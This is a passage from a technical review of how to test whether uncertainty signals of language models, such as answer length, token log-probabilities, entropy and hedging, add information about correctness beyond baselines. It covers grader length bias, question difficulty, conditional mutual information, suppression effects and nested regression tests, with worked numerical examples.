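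Format can explain why Althoubi's scores are higher, but not why Devic and colleagues' scores rose after training, since the questions were the same before and after. Althoubi's comparison within Qwen3 doesn't isolate the effect of training, because both modes use weights that have been through reasoning training. In that comparison, length scored slightly higher with reasoning on, at 0.868 against 0.838 for the 8B model and 0.865 against 0.854 for the 32B model. The case against a training effect therefore depends mainly on the two Gemma models.

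All the open-ended questions in Althoubi's study are mathematics, so format also coincides with subject. Some datasets in the other study, such as TriviaQA, have open answers too. The range of answer lengths is therefore a better explanation than format.

The two sets of results are compatible. Length can predict correctness well without reasoning training when problems require solutions of very different lengths, and reasoning training can make length a better predictor on questions where it was previously weak. Testing the Qwen2.5 models on MATH-500 before and after reasoning training would show whether training also matters on mathematics. Neither paper appears to have had full peer review yet. A workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026 accepted the paper by Devic and colleagues, and Althoubi's is a preprint.

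### When the grader depends on length too

A length effect can also come from the correctness labels. Many studies grade free-text answers with ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap. Its usual version combines precision, the share of the answer's words that match the reference in order, with recall, the share of the reference's words that the answer contains. The combined score, called F1, is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

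Suppose the reference is "Paris". The answer "Paris" has an F1 of 1. The answer "The capital of France is Paris" has a recall of 1 but a precision of 1/6, so its F1 is 0.29. With the common threshold of 0.5, the grader accepts the first answer and rejects the second, although both are correct. Any signature that favours short answers will then seem to predict correctness.

Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, distinguish this kind of error from random grading errors. Random errors add noise and can pull an AUROC towards 0.5, but they don't favour any one method. A short calculation shows why. Suppose a share a of the answers that the grader accepts are really wrong, and a share b of those it rejects are really right. If the errors are unrelated to the signature among answers that are really right, and also among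 those that are really wrong, then

measured AUROC − 0.5 = (1 − a − b) × (true AUROC − 0.5).

When a and b are both 0.1, a true AUROC of 0.80 becomes 0.74 and one of 0.70 becomes 0.66. Both signatures score lower, but the better one still ranks higher.

The ranking of signatures by AUROC can change when the grader's errors depend on something that also affects a signature. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 50 are right and 50 wrong, and half of each group is short. Length has no relation to correctness, so its true AUROC is 0.5. Now suppose the grader rejects 10 of the 25 answers that are long and right, and grades the rest correctly. It accepts 25 short and 15 long answers and rejects 25 short and 35 long ones. With the grader's labels, the AUROC of length rises to 0.604. A second signature that is unrelated to length and has a true AUROC of 0.60 falls to 0.583, so length now ranks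 above it.

Santilli and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice by keeping the answers the same and changing only the grader. They compared seven graders and eight uncertainty methods on four question-answering datasets and four models. To check which graders were accurate, they collected four human ratings for each of 450 answers. The ranking of the uncertainty methods changed with the grader. Two simple baselines, the numbers of tokens and characters in the answer, competed well under graders based on word overlap or text embeddings (numerical representations of meaning) but ranked last under judge models. The judge models agreed best with the human ratings, so the length baselines' success under the other graders came at least partly from the grading.

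This doesn't contradict the strong results for length in reasoning models. Santilli and colleagues studied questions with single answers, where extra words are often only phrasing. Althoubi studied problems that require long solutions and graded only the final number or option letter, so solution length couldn't directly affect the grading.

Althoubi notes that, even with exact matching, formatting failures make answer length look like a better predictor of correctness than it is for the Gemma models on multiple choice. Gemma-3-12B sometimes gave a computed value instead of an option letter, in 7% of its answers on GPQA-Diamond and 5% on MMLU-Pro, and the grader counted these as wrong. These answers tended to be longer than others, with a correlation of 0.475 between length and this kind of failure on MMLU-Pro.

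Santilli and colleagues recommend judge models, but only after comparing them with human ratings on the same task. A judge can share other biases with a signature. For example, if the same model judges the answers and produces the confidence scores, it may make the same mistakes in both roles. The style of an answer could also affect both the judge's ratings and the signature.

### Removing length from a score

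Vashurin and colleagues propose a simple correction. They fit a line that predicts the uncertainty score from length, then keep only the difference between the actual and predicted scores:

corrected score = score − (α × length + β),

where α is the slope of the line and β its intercept. This is residualising on length, and it needs no correctness labels.

Suppose the line predicts an uncertainty score of 0.2 + 0.005 × length in tokens. A 100-token answer scores 0.75 and a 20-token answer scores 0.40, so the long answer looks more uncertain. Subtracting their predicted scores of 0.70 and 0.30 leaves 0.05 for the long answer and 0.10 for the short one. After this correction, the short answer looks more uncertain because its score is further above the prediction for its length.

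Removing the effect of length suits translation, where Vashurin and colleagues found little relationship between length and quality. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, longer answers were less often right, so removing the effect of length would discard useful information. For such tasks, they fit a second line that predicts quality from length and subtract its prediction from the adjusted uncertainty score. If predicted quality in the example is 0.9 − 0.003 × length, it is 0.60 for the long answer and 0.84 for the short one. The final scores are −0.55 and −0.74, so the long answer again looks more uncertain. Fitting the second line requires some answers with quality labels.

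On GSM8K, the two-step correction raised the prediction rejection ratio, a measure of selective prediction, by 0.09 for perplexity and 0.08 for average next-token entropy, but did not raise it for summed log-probability. This fits the original biases. Perplexity made longer answers look more certain although they were more often wrong, while summed log-probability already made them look less certain. A measure based on the similarity of sampled answers, which depended little on length, also did not improve.

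These gains show only that length adds information to the uncertainty scores. The final score is the original score minus a multiple of length and a constant, so it combines two predictors. To find out whether the original score adds anything to length, researchers would have to compare the combination with length alone.

The correction also assumes a straight-line relationship with length. Vashurin and colleagues warn that this may be inadequate for multi-step reasoning, where uncertainty can change between phases. Althoubi instead replaced the values with their ranks before removing the effect of length, which also works for curved relationships that only rise or only fall. Althoubi's finding that a hedge count mostly reflected answer length comes from this rank-based version.

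### Comparing answers of similar length

Another way to control for length is to compare only answers of similar length, which doesn't require fitting a line. Braun and colleagues divided the answers for each model and benchmark into ten groups by length, calculated the AUROC within each group, and averaged the results. A signature then can't achieve a high AUROC just by ranking short answers above long ones. The table shows averages over their three models and four benchmarks.

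| Measure | AUROC, all answers | AUROC, answers of similar length |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Mean log-probability | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Average next-token entropy | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Highest next-token entropy at any position | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.68 | 0.66 |

Length predicted correctness better than every other measure in the table before the control was applied, but fell almost to chance afterward. It stayed slightly above chance because answers within a group still differ somewhat in length. The other measures lost much less predictive power, so most of it was independent of length. Among them, the highest next-token entropy lost the most, which makes sense because a longer answer has more positions where a high value can occur.

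Controlling for length can also improve a score. For Magistral 1.1, it raised the score of average next-token entropy from 0.608 to 0.626. Differences in length had obscured some of the information in entropy, so testing only the uncontrolled score would have underestimated the measure's value. *U-Space* mainly proposes a different measure, computed from hidden states, but these comparisons don't depend on it.

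### Adding length without adding information

Natural long answers differ from short ones in many ways besides length. To isolate length, Braun and colleagues had Gemma 4 answer 24 short factual questions, such as what colour snow is, with an empty reasoning trace. They then inserted counting ("1, 2, 3, …") into the trace and kept the question and answer the same. They tried 100 amounts of counting, up to 20,000 tokens, and checked each time that the model would still give the original answer if it always chose its most probable token. The counting was irrelevant to the question, so a measure of confidence in the answer should have stayed about the same.

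The summed negative log-probability rose steadily because every counting token added a little to it. Averages such as perplexity and next-token entropy moved towards the average for the counting tokens as these came to outnumber the others. Suppose 100 tokens have an average entropy of 0.5 and someone adds 900 counting tokens with an average of 0.01. The overall average falls to (50 + 9)/1,000 = 0.059, a drop of almost 90%, although the answer is the same.

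The probability of the first generated token barely changed, since it doesn't depend on later tokens. But its AUROC in the main comparison was only 0.533, and a measure that contains so little information can easily be insensitive to length.

The experiment shows that length alone can change both sums and averages, in opposite directions, so dividing by length is not enough to control for it. It can't show how much length distorts scores in ordinary use, because it used one model and a few very easy questions, and real reasoning rarely contains thousands of tokens of counting.

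### Ranking questions and ranking attempts

Controlling for length does not control for difficulty. An easy question and a hard one can both produce answers of 5,000 tokens. A signature that detects hard questions would predict correctness even if it contained no information about whether a particular attempt succeeded.

Suppose a model makes four attempts at each of three questions, and a signature gives the same value to every attempt at a question.

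| Question | Right attempts | Wrong attempts | Signature on every attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 3 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Medium | 2 | 2 | 0.6 |
| Hard | 1 | 3 | 0.3 |

The signature ranks the three questions perfectly by difficulty, but it gives all attempts at the same question the same score, so its AUROC within each question is 0.5. Of the 36 pairs of a right and a wrong attempt, 10 are pairs of attempts at the same question. The signature gets 5 points on those 10 pairs and 21 on the other 26. Its overall AUROC is therefore 26/36, or 0.72, which looks respectable even though the signature contains no information about individual attempts.

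More generally,

overall AUROC = w × AUROC within questions + (1 − w) × AUROC between questions,

where w is the share of pairs in which both attempts are at the same question. If a study collects one answer per question, w is zero and the AUROC contains no within-question evidence at all.

Collecting more answers hardly changes this. In Althoubi's study, Qwen3-8B with reasoning on answered each MATH-500 problem eight times, and about 171 of its 4,000 answers were wrong. Pooling the answers gives about 655,000 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. Each wrong answer can be paired with at most seven right answers to the same problem, so these make up at most 1,197 pairs, or 0.2%. The pooled AUROC would therefore be almost the same whether a signature ranked attempts at the same problem perfectly or no better than chance.

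A signature that only detects difficulty can help a system decide which questions to pass to a person, but it cannot help a system choose the best of several answers to one question, because the question's difficulty is the same for all of them.

Several standard baselines only rank questions. Semantic entropy has one value for a whole set of samples, and so does agreement when it is measured as the share of samples that give the most common answer. Both therefore estimate how unsure the model is about the question and cannot rank the samples. A signature that ranks samples for the same question would add information that these two measures lack by definition.

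On questions where all samples agree, a signature that separates right from wrong answers improves on agreement as a predictor of correctness. But the samples for each such question are either all right or all wrong, so right and wrong answers can only be compared across different questions. The signature may therefore be tracking how hard each question is for the model, and a separate estimate of difficulty might predict correctness just as well.

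### Estimating difficulty

The easiest proxy for difficulty to obtain is the length of the question. It requires neither correctness labels nor extra answers, but it is crude, since a one-line problem in number theory can be much harder than a long word problem about shopping. *Beyond Confidence* controlled for the lengths of the prompt and the response, so difficulty could still explain much of the remaining value of the effort ratings.

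The error rate of other models on a question is usually more informative than the question's length, because it reflects how hard the question is to answer. Researchers can often take it from existing results on the same benchmark. However, models find different questions hard. The repeated errors that Tan and colleagues found, for example, were mostly specific to one model, so other models' error rates may do little to predict them.

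Question difficulty is how likely a question is to be answered wrongly, and the closest proxy is the same model's error rate over repeated attempts. Repeated attempts take more compute, and a small number gives only a rough estimate. If a model has a 90% chance of answering a question correctly, it will get eight out of eight attempts right 43% of the time, and the question will then look the same as one the model never gets wrong. None of these proxies controls for difficulty completely.

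When researchers estimate a question's difficulty from the success rate over repeated attempts, including the attempt they want to predict leaks part of its correctness label into the predictor. Leaving that attempt out gives wrong attempts a higher estimated success rate than right attempts at the same question. For example, if four of eight attempts are right, the estimate is 3/7 for each right attempt and 4/7 for each wrong one. Researchers can avoid both problems by estimating difficulty from one batch of attempts and testing the signature on another.

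Measuring difficulty by other models' error rates or by repeated attempts requires known correct answers, which are available in a study but usually not when someone is using the model. A signature that no longer predicts correctness after controlling for difficulty has no information about individual attempts. It may still help users estimate difficulty, since they have no direct measure of it. For that purpose, it should be compared with baselines the user can compute, such as agreement and length.

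### Holding the question fixed

Devic and colleagues report that trace length remains a strong signal after they control for question difficulty, but Althoubi notes that it becomes less useful on the hardest subsets of Devic and colleagues' data. The explanation Devic and colleagues favour is that longer traces contain more points at which the model was uncertain how to continue. If so, length should also help distinguish attempts at the same question, at least when some attempts contain more of these points than others.

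A more direct method compares only attempts at the same question, so it needs no proxy for difficulty. A regression can do this by giving each question its own baseline and using only differences from that baseline. In the three-question example, the signature is the same for every attempt at a given question, so its apparent predictive value disappears.

The preprint *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) applies this method to features of reasoning traces in two sets of tasks, H-ARC and Cortes. Its regressions give every question and every agent (a system attempting the questions) a separate baseline and also control for length. With these controls, hedging was still related to correctness on H-ARC, where correct attempts had 0.435 fewer hedging markers per 1,000 characters than wrong ones (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.69 fewer). On Cortes, the estimate was 0.817 fewer,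 but the interval ran from 2.45 fewer to 0.82 more, so it is unclear whether there was a difference.

Other features differed less consistently between right and wrong attempts across the two tasks. Wrong attempts repeated more five-word sequences on Cortes, but there was no clear difference on H-ARC. Vocabulary variety, the number of different words divided by the total, was higher in right attempts on Cortes and slightly lower in right attempts on H-ARC. The frequency of self-corrections had no clear relationship with correctness on either task.

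These regressions estimate how a feature differs between right and wrong attempts, so they don't measure how much using it would improve AUROC. They also control only for difficulty that all the agents share. If a question is unusually hard for one agent, that agent may hedge more and fail more often on it, and neither the agent's baseline nor the question's would account for this. Comparing repeated attempts by the same agent at the same question would remove this difference.

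## What it means for a feature to add information

Controlling for length or difficulty tests whether a signature adds to one particular variable. The general claim involves three: the correctness label Y, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the baseline set B, and the signature S. The signature adds information if Y is not independent of S given B. It adds nothing if

P(Y = 1 | B, S) = P(Y = 1 | B)

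for every combination of values that occurs. In that case, someone who already knows the baselines never has a reason to change their estimate that an answer is right after learning the signature.

### Measuring the addition

Log loss gives the size of the addition. A forecaster who gives an answer a probability q of being right has a loss of −log q if it is right and −log(1 − q) if it is wrong. To minimise the average loss, the forecaster should set q to the actual share of right answers among those with the same baseline values. The loss that remains is the conditional entropy, written H(Y|B) for forecasts from the baselines and H(Y|B, S) for forecasts that also use the signature. The difference is the conditional mutual information:

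I(Y; S | B) = H(Y|B) − H(Y|B, S).

The conditional mutual information I(Y; S | B) is the most that adding the signature S to B can reduce average log loss. It is never negative, and it is zero exactly when Y is independent of S given B.

Suppose half of a model's answers have high agreement and 80% of those are right, while the other half have low agreement and 40% are right. Forecasting 60% for every answer gives a loss of 0.673 nats, and using agreement lowers it to 0.587. Suppose also that a signature divides the high-agreement answers into two equal groups, one 95% right and the other 65% right, but has no relation to correctness among the low-agreement answers. Using both agreement and the signature lowers the loss to 0.548, so the signature adds 0.039 nats of information beyond agreement.

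To measure what the signature adds to the baseline, we can train one predictor on the baseline and another on both, then subtract the first score from the second. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) use this method in *Conditional probing* to study grammatical information inside language models. They explain why comparing separate scores isn't enough by imagining a representation that contains a word's part of speech only when the word itself doesn't settle it. Few words are ambiguous, so the representation predicts parts of speech worse than the word alone does, yet it contains exactly the information that the word lacks. In ELMo, an older language model, one layer led the next by 0.04 bits on parts of speech when each was scored without the baseline, but by 0.02 bits when the baseline was included with both.

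### A strong signature that adds nothing

A signature that copies agreement lowers the loss in the example from 0.673 to 0.587 nats on its own, as agreement does, but it doesn't lower the loss further when added to agreement. Any quantity calculated from the baseline alone, such as perplexity when the baseline is mean log-probability, also adds no information to that baseline. Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, use the term "redundancy" for the information that two variables both provide about a third.

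New features are rarely exact copies of standard uncertainty measures, but they can overlap with them. The preprint *When are likely answers right?* (2026) compared ways of generating answers from Qwen3-8B on MATH-500. Methods that favour outputs with high overall probability produced higher log-probabilities per token and smoother changes from one token to the next. Smoothness may therefore be largely redundant with log-probability, but a comparison of generation methods can't show whether smoothness helps predict which answers are right.

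A correlation between a signature and the baseline also does not show that the signature is redundant. *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection* (Guyon and Elisseeff, 2003) describes two features that each average 1 in one class and −1 in the other, with independent noise of standard deviation 1. With equally large classes, the features have a correlation of 0.5 and the same AUROC, 0.921. Averaging them cancels some of the noise and raises the AUROC to 0.977. Averaging would not help if the two features had identical noise. Two signatures that measure the same underlying uncertainty can therefore add information to each other if their errors differ.

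### A useless signature that adds a lot

A signature can also have no relation to correctness and still improve the prediction. Suppose the baseline has a correlation of 0.5 with correctness, the signature has a correlation of 0 with correctness, and the two have a correlation of 0.6 with each other. In a linear regression, the baseline alone explains 0.5² = 0.25 of the variance in correctness. Tu, Gunnell and Gilthorpe (2008), in *Simpson's Paradox, Lord's Paradox, and Suppression Effects are the same phenomenon*, give the formula for the two together, here with r for a correlation:

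explained variance = r(Y, B)² / (1 − r(B, S)²) = 0.25 / 0.64 = 0.39.

The extra 0.14 comes from the baseline. The signature predicts 36% of the baseline's variance, and that part is unrelated to correctness. Subtracting it leaves a remainder with 64% of the variance but the same covariance with correctness, so the correlation rises from 0.5 to 0.5/√0.64 = 0.625, whose square is 0.39. Statisticians call this suppression because the signature suppresses noise in the baseline. Tu and colleagues credit Paul Horst with first exploring it, in educational research in 1941.

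Answer length can add information to summed log-probability even when it doesn't predict correctness by itself, as on questions where long answers are right as often as short ones. The sum depends on both the model's confidence and the length of its answer, and a regression that includes length can separate the two. Length and the sum are negatively correlated, and the sign of that correlation affects the sign of the weight on length but not the explained variance.

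Dividing the sum by length is a cruder correction and can overcorrect. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) compared the log-probabilities that language models assigned to singular and plural verbs. After the early stages of training, a two-token singular verb always had a higher mean log-probability than its one-token plural, whichever form was grammatical, presumably because the second token of a word is easy to predict from the first. Length can therefore add information to the mean as well as to the sum.

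*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme case in which the baseline B equals the outcome Y minus the signature S. If Y and S are independent and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1, B can be −1, 0 or 1. The answer is right when B is 1 and wrong when B is −1, but it can be either when B is 0. The baseline alone has an AUROC of 0.875 and the signature alone 0.5. Together they identify every right answer, because Y = B + S.

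A signature can add information beyond the baseline set even if it doesn't differ between right and wrong answers. Such a signature is called a suppressor, and a researcher who screens candidates by their individual AUROCs would discard it. A large weight in a combined predictor therefore doesn't show that right and wrong answers differ on that signature. Haufe and colleagues report that SHAP and LIME, two popular methods for explaining a predictor's output, both assign importance to suppressors.

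### Two features that work only together

In the next example, a quarter of the answers fall into each cell of the table.

| | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|
| One-step question | 80% right | 20% right |
| Multi-step question | 20% right | 80% right |

Short and long answers are each right 50% of the time, and so are answers to each type of question. Predicting correctness from either feature alone gives a log loss of 0.693 nats, the same as predicting 50% for every answer. Using both features lowers it to 0.500 nats. A linear regression on the two features can detect suppression, but it can detect this pattern only if it includes a term for their product.

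Williams and Beer call information that is available only from two variables together synergy. Their other example of it is the exclusive-or function, where the outcome is 1 if exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. They divide the information about an outcome into parts that only one variable provides, the redundant part and the synergy. From their equations,

information in S alone = unique part of S + redundancy,

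information S adds to B = unique part of S + synergy.

Including the baseline therefore removes the redundancy and adds the synergy. The signature adds less information to the baseline than it carries alone if redundancy exceeds synergy, and more if synergy is larger. A suppressor that is independent of correctness carries no information about it alone, so everything it adds is synergy.

### Can a feature of the token probabilities add to them?

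Many signatures, including measures of smoothness, are calculated from token probabilities. Such a signature can't add information about correctness if the baseline set contains the whole sequence of probabilities. The signature is then a function of the baseline, and no function of a variable contains more information about correctness than the variable itself, a result called the data processing inequality.

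However, baseline sets usually contain a summary of the sequence rather than the whole sequence, and a signature can add information that the summary discarded. For example, an answer with four tokens that each have a log-probability of −0.2 and an answer with three tokens at 0 and one at −0.8 both have a mean of −0.2. If answers with a single doubtful token are wrong more often, the lowest log-probability in the answer adds information to the mean, though none to the full sequence.

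Other summaries rank these two answers differently. The log-probabilities correspond to probabilities of 0.82 for each token of the first answer, and of 1, 1, 1 and 0.45 for the tokens of the second. The average probability is therefore higher for the second answer (0.86 against 0.82), even though it contains the doubtful token, while the mean log-probability is the same for both. The preprint *Probability is Not Enough* (2026) describes both scores as measures of confidence in a whole output, along with a third that weights each token by its relevance. It also warns that a product of selected token probabilities depends on how many tokens the method selects, so it is unclear where the product's predictive value comes from.

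The same formula can produce different baselines depending on which tokens it includes. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) calculates the geometric mean of the token probabilities twice, once over the graded answer and once over everything the model generates. Four-fifths of the generated tokens are formatting or a separate field with a more detailed answer. A signature might therefore add information to the second average only because it depends more on the tokens of the graded answer.

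A claim that a feature adds information to "token probability" must specify how the probabilities are summarized and over which tokens, and should specify which probabilities are available. Next-token entropy also depends on the probabilities of tokens the model could have written but didn't, so it can add information even when the probability of every written token is known.

### Information, fitted models and decisions

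Conditional mutual information describes a population of answers and assumes an ideal forecaster. Researchers have a limited number of answers and a particular kind of predictor, which may fail to use the available information. In the table of short and long answers, the second feature adds 0.193 nats, but a linear predictor without a product term gains nothing from it. A more flexible predictor could find the pattern, but if it has few answers to learn from, it might fit noise and do worse on new ones.

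A feature can also improve a fitted model without adding information. Suppose short, medium and long answers are equally common, and 50%, 80% and 50% of them are right. A linear predictor that codes length as −1, 0 and 1 can't use length, because accuracy neither rises nor falls overall, so it forecasts 60% for every answer and has a loss of 0.673 nats. Adding the square of length lets the predictor separate medium answers from the rest and lowers the loss to 0.629 nats, even though the square is computed from length alone.

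*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) provides a measure for such cases. It uses the lowest loss achievable within a chosen family of predictors, such as linear ones, rather than the lowest loss any forecaster could achieve. With no restriction on the family, the measure equals ordinary mutual information, and under certain restrictions it equals the explained variance. Hewitt and colleagues extend it to information beyond a baseline. They illustrate its purpose with an encrypted document, which has the same mutual information with its topic as the readable version but is of little use without the key. According to *Data Checklist* (2024), a computed feature creates no new information but can make existing information more usable.

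A signature calculated from the full sequence of token probabilities adds no information to that sequence, but it can still help a specific kind of predictor. A more flexible predictor given the same sequence might not need it.

A feature may improve a model's fit without changing any decision. In the first example, the signature divides high-agreement answers into groups that are 95% and 65% right. A system that accepts any answer with at least a 60% chance of being right accepts both groups and rejects the low-agreement answers, with or without the signature. With a threshold of 75%, adding the signature makes the system reject the 65% group, which raises accuracy on accepted answers from 80% to 95% but halves their number.

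### Why the result depends on the baselines and the questions

Adding baselines can lower or raise a signature's increment. Length may add information to summed log-probability, but it adds nothing once mean log-probability is included, because length is the sum divided by the mean. In the table of short and long answers, length adds nothing to an empty baseline set but adds 0.193 nats to one that contains the type of question. A signature's increment over one baseline set therefore gives no general upper or lower limit on its increment over a larger set.

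How much a feature adds also depends on how well the baseline measures what it is meant to measure. Westfall and Yarkoni simulated 120 summer days on which heat increased both ice-cream sales and deaths in swimming pools. The correlation between sales and deaths was 0.49. It fell to 0.33 after controlling for people's ratings of how hot it felt, and to −0.02 after controlling for the recorded temperature. Sales added information about deaths beyond the ratings, which were a noisy measure of temperature, but none beyond temperature itself. Estimates of question difficulty are also noisy, so a feature can add information beyond an estimate without adding any beyond the true difficulty.

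Conditional mutual information depends on the mix of questions because it is an average over answers. In the agreement example, the signature adds 0.077 nats among high-agreement answers and nothing among the rest. The average is 0.039 nats if half of the answers are high-agreement, but 0.008 if a tenth are. A signature can therefore seem much less informative on a new benchmark even if it works just as well on each type of answer.

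The model's overall accuracy also limits how much information a feature can add. The baselines and the signature together can remove at most 0.673 nats of loss for a model that is right 60% of the time, and at most 0.056 nats for one that is right 99% of the time. Psychological tests have the same problem when a condition is rare or very common. Hunsley and Meyer, citing Anastasi's textbook, report that even a valid test is likely to add extremely little in those cases.

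Mixing populations can reverse a relationship. In simulated data from Tu and colleagues, high blood pressure affected 27.2% of men with a low birth weight and 36.2% of those with a high one. Among men who currently weighed 90 kg or less, the figures were 23.1% and 19.9%, and among heavier men they were 56.9% and 55.0%. Low birth weight was associated with lower risk overall but higher risk in both adult-weight groups, because men born small tended to weigh less as adults. Pooling benchmarks can cause the same problem. For example, Qwen3-8B's reasoning-mode answers were longer on AIME than on GPQA-Diamond, but more often right. Including the benchmark in the baseline set avoids this.

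### The limits of testing

*The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (Shah and Peters, 2018) proves that no statistical test can establish conditional dependence without some assumptions when a baseline is continuous, as log-probability is. If a test has at most a 5% chance of a false positive in every possible population where the signature adds nothing, it also has at most a 5% chance of detecting added information in any population where the signature does add some. This remains true with more data and with a correctness label that has only two values.

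The baseline might contain the relevant information in a form that nobody thinks to check. *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the baseline is a number, and the signature and the outcome each equal its thirtieth decimal digit plus their own noise. The signature and the outcome are then strongly related, and the baseline appears irrelevant. But the baseline contains the digit, so the signature adds nothing to it. A test that never reports an addition in such cases must also miss real additions that look the same.

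Many practical tests have a weaker guarantee. In each population where the signature adds nothing, their false-positive rate eventually settles at or below 5% as the sample grows, but no single sample size is guaranteed to be large enough for all such populations. Sutherland (2026) resolved an open question in the preprint *Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable* by showing that no such test can detect every real addition. Each one detects some real additions hardly more often than 5% of the time, however large the sample. Sutherland also constructs a test of this kind that eventually detects every addition above a chosen size.

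Researchers can avoid the impossibility result in several ways. If the baseline takes only a few values, they can test the signature separately at each one. Agreement among eight samples has at most eight values, so this is feasible for agreement alone, but not when the baseline also includes log-probability. They can also assume that the chance of a right answer changes gradually with log-probability, so that answers with nearly equal values are comparable. This assumption is plausible, and it rules out cases where correctness depends on the thirtieth decimal place of the log-probability. Even then, common tests can produce false positives, which He and colleagues trace to errors in estimating how the other variables depend on the baseline. For example, if the relationship between correctness and log-probability is curved and the researcher fits a straight line, a signature that follows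 the curve will seem to add information.

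## Partial correlation and nested regression

Partial correlation and nested regression are the usual ways to test whether a signature adds information to a baseline set when the number of answers is limited. Partial correlation measures how strongly the signature and correctness correlate after the baseline's influence is removed from both. Nested regression predicts correctness from the baseline set, with and without the signature, and compares the fits. The two methods are closely related and share most of their weaknesses.

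### Partial correlation

Suppose length is the only baseline. We fit a straight line that predicts the signature from length and keep the residuals, as Vashurin and colleagues did with uncertainty scores. We then do the same for correctness, coding right answers as 1 and wrong answers as 0. The partial correlation is the ordinary correlation between the two sets of residuals.

To derive a formula, rescale the signature S, correctness Y and length L so that each has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and write r for a correlation. The best line for predicting S from L then has a slope of r(S, L), and the best line for Y has a slope of r(Y, L). The remainders are

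S − r(S, L) × L and Y − r(Y, L) × L.

Their variances are 1 − r(S, L)² and 1 − r(Y, L)². Multiplying the two remainders and averaging over answers gives their covariance, r(Y, S) − r(Y, L) × r(S, L). A correlation is a covariance divided by both standard deviations, so

partial correlation = [r(Y, S) − r(Y, L) × r(S, L)] / √[(1 − r(Y, L)²) × (1 − r(S, L)²)].

Suppose a signature has a correlation of 0.30 with correctness. Length, scored so that shorter answers get higher values, has a correlation of 0.50 with correctness and 0.60 with the signature. The numerator is 0.30 − 0.50 × 0.60 = 0, so the partial correlation is 0. The signature correlates with correctness only as much as we would expect from its overlap with length. If the signature's correlation with correctness were 0.40, the partial correlation would be 0.10/√(0.75 × 0.64) = 0.14.

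Residualising the signature but not correctness gives the semipartial correlation. With the correlation of 0.40, it is 0.10/√0.64 = 0.125. Its square, 0.016, is the increase in explained variance from adding the signature to a linear regression on length, from 0.250 to 0.266. Dividing that increase by the 0.75 of the variance that length leaves unexplained gives 0.021, the square of the partial correlation. *Bayesian estimation of explained variance in ANOVA designs* gives both relationships in a general form for several baselines.

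A large partial correlation can therefore accompany a tiny gain when the baselines are strong. If the baselines explain 90% of the variance and a signature explains one more percentage point, the partial correlation is √(0.01/0.10), or 0.32. A paper should report which of the two correlations it uses. Hunsley and Meyer also ask researchers to publish the full table of correlations between their variables, so that readers can calculate increments the original researchers didn't.

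### Nested logistic regression

Correlation is poorly suited to measuring how well a signature predicts correctness, because an answer is either right or wrong. A continuous signature can't reach a correlation of 1 with a binary outcome, even if it separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly. For a normally distributed signature, the highest possible correlation is 0.80 when half of the answers are right, 0.59 when 90% are right and 0.27 when 99% are right. Correlations from models with different accuracies are therefore hard to compare. Linear regression can also predict probabilities below 0 or above 1.

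Logistic regression avoids both problems by predicting the log-odds of a right answer, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the chance that the answer is right. The smaller and larger models are

log-odds = b₀ + b₁ × length,

log-odds = b₀ + b₁ × length + b₂ × signature.

The two models are nested because setting b₂ to 0 turns the larger model into the smaller one. Fitting each model means finding the weights that maximise the log-likelihood, the sum over all answers of the log probability the model assigns to the actual label.

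The larger model always fits the data it was fitted to at least as well as the smaller model does, since setting b₂ to 0 gives the smaller model. The likelihood-ratio test checks whether the improvement is larger than chance would produce. Its statistic is twice the difference between the two models' log-likelihoods. If the signature adds nothing, the statistic approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom for each added weight.

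Suppose 1,000 answers give log-likelihoods of −560 without the signature and −555 with it. The likelihood-ratio statistic is 2 × 5 = 10. With one added weight, a useless signature would produce a value at least this high about 0.2% of the time (p ≈ 0.002). However, the average log loss, which is the negative log-likelihood divided by the number of answers, fell by only 0.005 nats, from 0.560 to 0.555.

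That is a small gain. If 75% of the answers are right, forecasting a 75% chance for every answer gives an average loss of 0.562 nats per answer. A signature would lower this loss by about 0.005 nats if it split the answers into two halves, one just over 79% right and the other just under 71%. The test statistic grows with the number of answers even when the gain per answer stays the same.

| Answers | Gain per answer (nats) | Statistic | p |
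|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.005 | 1 | 0.32 |
| 384 | 0.005 | 3.84 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 0.005 | 10 | 0.002 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 100 | below 10⁻²⁰ |

In *Quantifying the added value of new biomarkers*, Cook (2018) recommends the likelihood-ratio test as the first check on a new medical marker, because a marker that can't improve the likelihood is unlikely to affect treatment. She warns that a significant improvement may still be too small to matter, or confined to a few patients. Criteria that penalise extra variables don't rule out either problem. For each added weight, the Akaike criterion requires the statistic to exceed 2, and the Bayesian criterion requires it to exceed the logarithm of the sample size, which is 6.9 for 1,000 answers. The signature passes both. Even a useless signature improves the fit, by an average of 0.0005 nats per answer in this example, so a paper should estimate the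 gain on answers it did not use for fitting.

The gain also depends on the user combining the predictors with the fitted weights. *Effects of predictor weighting methods on incremental validity* (2017) found that in some personnel selection settings, a second predictor stops helping, or even hurts, if employers weight both predictors equally. With equal weights, adding the signature that has a partial correlation of 0 to length lowers the correlation with correctness from 0.50 to 0.45.

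### Testing a gain in AUROC instead

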